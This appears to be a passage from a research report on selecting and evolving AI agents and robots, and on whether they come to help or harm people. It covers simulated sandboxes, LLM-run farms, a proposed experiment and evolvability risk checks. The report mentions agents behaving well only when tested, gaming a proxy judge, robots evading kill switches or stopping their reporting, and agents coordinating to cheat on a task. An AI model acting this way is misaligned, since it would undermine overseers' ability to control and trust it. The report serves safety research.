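*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes testing agents in "simboxes", simulated worlds sealed off from the real one. The agents would grow up and learn among other agents, and developers would use the results to improve the next design. The developers would act as breeders, selecting among designs.

The tests put an agent in situations where its actions greatly affect others. Panels of human judges then score how closely it acts as the others would want. The agents never find out about the scores, so they can't learn to please the judges. In the hardest test, one agent gains power over its world. It can keep that power at everyone else's expense, or give up its life to revive and empower the others. The losers could also look at several such worlds and pick the one they would rather live in.

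These experiments work only if the agents don't know they are being tested. Cannell would replace technology with magic in the simulated worlds, so that the agents don't know what computers are. The worlds would also need to exclude religions that promise an afterlife as a reward for good conduct, since an agent might be kind just to earn it. The test wouldn't work on today's language models, because their training data covers both simulations and heaven.

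Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022) describes simboxes as promising but expresses doubt that developers could afford enough computing power to make them realistic. A more realistic world may also be harder to isolate. According to the review, a small village is probably enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but a larger society would be needed to show how an agent treats outgroups. An agent in a small world might also seem unambitious only because there is little for it to take. One reader commented that the test is useless unless the other inhabitants are intelligent and humanlike, and that nobody can make such inhabitants without copying human minds into computers. Language models can now play a villager fairly well, so this objection is weaker than it was in 2022.

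The doubt about outgroups matters most here, because humans would be the outgroup. An agent could get a perfect score just by being kind to other agents. Cannell expects agents that learn to recognise and empower others in general to do the same for humans, but an experiment would have to test whether they do.

In 2023, Effective Altruism Forum user ozb suggested that agents should learn among others of very different intelligence. The strong might learn to respect the weak, because each agent would expect to meet a smarter one eventually and several weak agents could defeat a strong one together. This is closer to the situation people may face. But an agent could learn which weak agents have allies and respect only those.

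Two other projects study social behaviour among agents in simple simulated worlds. Metta AI explores whether kinship and mate selection, with rewards shared as in a family, make agents more cooperative. The company Softmax studies how agents learn their roles from one another.

### Farms that could share with people

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, measured what evolving agents gave to humans. An OpenAI language model made the decisions for 100 simulated farms, following each farm's written rules. Half grew barley and half grew hops, so they had to trade to make beer. Each farm then divided its beer between humans and its own expansion.

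In every round, 40 farms died. Surviving farms that had invested more in expansion were more likely to take over the vacant places, and the new farms inherited their rules. The language model also revised each farm's rules after every round. Giving beer to humans was altruism in the strict sense, because it reduced a farm's chance of passing its rules on to new farms.

Every farm in a run started with the same rules, including one to give humans at least half of its beer. Chassang compared four sets of starting rules, with ten runs of 100 rounds each.

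| Starting rules | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse farms that aren't selective about partners | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Same, but share less and trade more freely when sharing is rare | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

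Sharing declined over time under all four sets of rules. Under the first three, it averaged only about 6% in the last 20 rounds.

A simple model shows why refusing to trade with selfish farms doesn't protect sharing permanently. Suppose that sharers give away half their beer and trade only with each other, and that a fraction u of farms are selfish and keep everything. A selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability u and invests all its beer, so it expands at a rate of u. A sharer finds one with probability 1 − u and invests half, so it expands at a rate of (1 − u)/2. These rates are equal when u is 1/3, so selfish farms take over once they exceed a third of the population, while sharers need more than two thirds. If mutations keep occurring in both directions, they will push the population over the first threshold much more often than the second. The fourth set of rules reduces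 the sharers' disadvantage because its farms give away less when they are losing.

Rule replacement, rather than selection, may have caused some of the decline. In each round, every farm had a one in four chance that the model would replace one of its rules from scratch. If each of a farm's ten places for rules was equally likely to be picked, the sharing rule had a 2.5% chance of disappearing per round, and only about 8% of lineages would have kept it for 100 rounds even without selection. Revision could also have brought the rule back. To separate the two causes, researchers would need runs in which farms are copied at random, like the control that Pilgrim and colleagues used in their simulated market.

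The humans in this game also do nothing except receive beer. Chassang removed human control to test whether agents could regulate one another's behaviour. But the game therefore leaves out the targeted help that alignment depends on in Lo and Zhao's model.

### An illustrative design

The following design is this report's own illustration, and nobody has run it. It adds human help and the missing controls.

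Each population has 100 simulated agents and one stand-in for a person, which a program controls, in an arena with food. Each agent inherits a small neural network that controls its behaviour. Agents can move, eat, give energy to others, hit them, and accept or refuse a mate. They have separate sensors for other agents and for the stand-in, so they can evolve to treat the two differently but don't have to. The stand-in gathers food, can give energy away, and loses energy when an agent hits it.

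After each generation, a program ranks the agents and draws the parents by lottery, with better odds for higher ranks. This avoids the distortion caused by copying only the top scorers. The four regimes differ in what determines the ranking.

| Regime | What an agent's rank depends on |
|---|---|
| Random reproduction | Chance |
| Survival | How long it went without running out of energy |
| Mate choice | How many other agents accepted it as a mate |
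| Human choice | How well it treated the stand-in in a short test |

Parents pair at random, except under mate choice, where they breed with agents that accepted them. Every agent can sense how often a possible mate has recently helped or hit others. None of the mating experiments described earlier let agents choose mates based on such a record.

Each regime comes in two versions, which makes eight groups. In one version, the stand-in gives energy to agents that have recently helped it. In the other, it gives the same total to agents picked at random. Lo and Zhao's model predicts that selection favours helpfulness only when help is targeted. The effect should be strongest under survival, where energy determines rank. Under random reproduction, targeting can't affect which agents breed, so any difference between the two versions must come from chance or a software fault.

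All eight groups have the same arena, food, energy use per action and run length (500 generations, for example). Agents can accept or refuse mates even in regimes where this doesn't affect reproduction. Pasichnyk's mating run lacked such controls.

### Counting help and attacks

An encounter begins when an agent comes within two body lengths of another agent or the stand-in. For each population, the researchers calculate gifts and hits per encounter, separately for encounters with agents and with the stand-in. Raw counts would be misleading, since 30 hits in 1,000 encounters is a much lower rate than 20 hits in 100. The number of encounters matters too, because agents that run away from the stand-in rarely get a chance to hit it.

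The researchers also need a rule for calling a population aggressive toward people. They could require that its agents hit the stand-in during more than 10% of encounters and more often than their ancestors did. They should set this threshold before the runs start, or they might later choose the one that gives the most striking result.

The program saves the first generation and tests it beside the last one under identical conditions. The first generation's random controllers will sometimes hit the stand-in by accident, so only the difference between the two generations is due to evolution.

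Next, both generations encounter the stand-in under unfamiliar conditions. It might lie on the ground, carry food, be twice its usual size or compete with them for the only charging point. The researchers should also measure behaviour in the ordinary arena, with no cues that a test is under way, because digital organisms in Avida evolved to stop replicating only when they were being tested.

The populations bred by human choice then continue for another 200 generations in three branches. In the first, the stand-in keeps choosing the parents. In the second, the agents that survive become the parents, and in the third, parents are picked at random. If friendliness fades under survival but not under random reproduction, selection is removing it. If it fades equally fast in both, mutation is enough to explain the loss.

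### Results that would count against each hypothesis

| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Survival selection makes agents attack people | Populations turn aggressive toward the stand-in no more often under survival than under random reproduction |
| Mate choice makes agents peaceful with one another | Agents hit each other as often under mate choice as under random reproduction |
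| Peace among agents extends to people | Populations whose agents seldom hit each other hit the stand-in as often as other populations do |
| Targeted help favours helpfulness | Under survival, agents help the stand-in equally often whether or not its help is targeted |
| Breeding for friendliness has lasting effects | The improvement over the ancestors disappears in new settings, or soon after human choice stops |

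Finding no difference means little if the agents couldn't have evolved one. The human-choice groups test whether they could. If even direct selection for friendliness doesn't change how agents treat the stand-in, their sensors or controllers are probably too limited for the other groups' results to be informative. A ninth group, bred to attack the stand-in as the Siberian rats were bred to attack hands, would provide the same check for aggression.

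### How many populations the experiment needs

The 100 agents in a population share ancestors and surroundings, so they don't count as 100 independent results. The researchers have to compare whole populations. If a proportion p₁ of populations turn aggressive in one group and p₂ in another, the number needed in each group is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

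where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

For rates of 20% and 50%, p̄ is 0.35 and the formula gives (1.32 + 0.54)²/0.09, or about 38.5. Each group therefore needs 39 populations, and the eight groups need 312 in total. The number depends heavily on the difference between the two rates.

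| Rates to tell apart | Populations per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 |
| 20% and 50% | 39 |
| 20% and 30% | 294 |

Four regimes give six pairs to compare, and each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level by six corrects for this but raises the number of populations needed per group from 39 to 60. Ten runs per group, the number Chassang used, could detect only a very large difference in a yes-or-no outcome, but they are more informative about a quantity such as the amount of beer shared.

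It also takes many populations to test whether agents that are peaceful with each other are peaceful toward people. With 39 populations in a group, the correlation between hitting other agents and hitting the stand-in for a human would have to be about 0.44 or higher for an experiment to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it.

If each evolved population has probability p of turning aggressive, the chance that none of n populations does is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so if an experiment finds no aggressive populations, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. With 39 peaceful populations, p could still be as high as about 8%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 populations with none aggressive, and the bound would apply only to the settings tested.

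### A program in place of a person

Having a real person in the arena throughout would require 156,000 sessions (312 populations for 500 generations each), or 13,000 hours at five minutes per session. The design therefore uses a program instead, but agents may evolve to exploit its quirks. For instance, if the program counts every transfer of energy as help, agents could repeatedly give it tiny amounts to collect larger gifts in return.

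Using several programs with different habits to control the stand-in would make such tricks less useful. Real people could also control it during the final tests. If the agents treated it differently under human control, the earlier results would be poor evidence of how they would treat people. Even if the agents treated it the same, they would only have met a figure on a screen, which can't be injured and doesn't react as a frightened person would.

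The small size of the controllers is a more serious limit. They can evolve to approach a figure or hit it, but they have no concept of a human being. A capable language model has one, and its training gives it habits toward people before any selection begins. Researchers could repeat the design with language models that inherit written rules, as on Chassang's farms. They would then need the random-reproduction groups to separate the effects of selection from those of rewriting the rules. Experiments with small controllers would test the theory of selection, but they wouldn't show how a particular AI model will behave.

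### Hazards of evolving physical robots

Physical robots would make the encounters more realistic and more dangerous. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers et al., 2021) describes three risks. Robots that reproduce quickly could use up space, energy and materials. Robots selected for a task could evolve harmful ways of doing it, such as dismantling houses for the stone or attacking people who get in the way. Robots that became more capable than people could run people's lives, even if they did so kindly. The first two risks don't require human-level intelligence, since large numbers of cooperating robots could do serious damage even if each were only as intelligent as an animal.

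Eiben and colleagues' main safeguard is to let robots reproduce only in a central facility. Its staff could limit the number of robots, inspect each new genome before building the robot, and test the robot before releasing it. They could also stop evolution with a "kill switch" that shuts the facility down, although this wouldn't stop robots already outside. The researchers also suggest running simulations to forecast where evolution is heading and giving robots values such as having no wish to reproduce independently.

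Evolution could undermine each of these safeguards. Robots might find another way to reproduce, which the paper considers very unlikely, and engineers could guard against this by controlling the supply of an essential component. Robots might also stop reporting their data, which the paper considers more realistic, so engineers could fit every robot with a flight recorder. Built-in values could mutate, so the facility would have to check them in every new robot.

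Robots could also evolve to be lovable. Big eyes or charming sounds might lead people to give a robot extra energy, let it reproduce or avoid using the kill switch. This is a particular problem for the plan to breed artificial pets, because users would pick the creatures they like. Eiben and colleagues add that people may come to see evolving robots as a form of life that deserves protection, and so hesitate to shut them down.

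In 2021, some researchers expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve with little human help to arrive within a decade. No 3D printer could then make a complete working robot, so robot arms had to combine printed parts with ready-made batteries, sensors and processors. As long as people supply those ready-made parts, they have a simple means of control.

### Thresholds for software that can evolve

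Software needs no such parts, so the corresponding controls have to cover copying and access to computers. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that checks an AI system for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances of itself without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and can be inherited.
- Something varies them, such as rewriting, further training or merging models.
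- Some variants do better than others, for example by earning money, holding users' attention or evading controls.
- It can affect the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or similar means.

The illustrative design deliberately includes inheritance, variation and selection. To keep it safe, the researchers would have to leave out the other two properties by ensuring that only their own program can copy agents and that nothing in the arena connects to the internet. They should also keep the aggressive populations contained after the experiment ends.

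Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of what each version inherited. They would also set conditions for release, such as that an agent must not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and that it must pass shutdown tests the developers specified in advance. An auditor could check several of these today. But most of the conditions are yes-or-no rules, and the proposal doesn't give a level of variation or selection at which a system becomes dangerous.

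Records of models and their prompts might also miss some inheritance. Chassang describes a recent attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents coordinated through a message board they had set up. One agent passed on its research into cheating at its task, along with a mistaken belief about how the task was scored, which a later agent accepted. There is no sign in the reports that any agent made a full copy of itself. Ideas spread through the text the agents left for one another, so an auditor would have to track that text as well.
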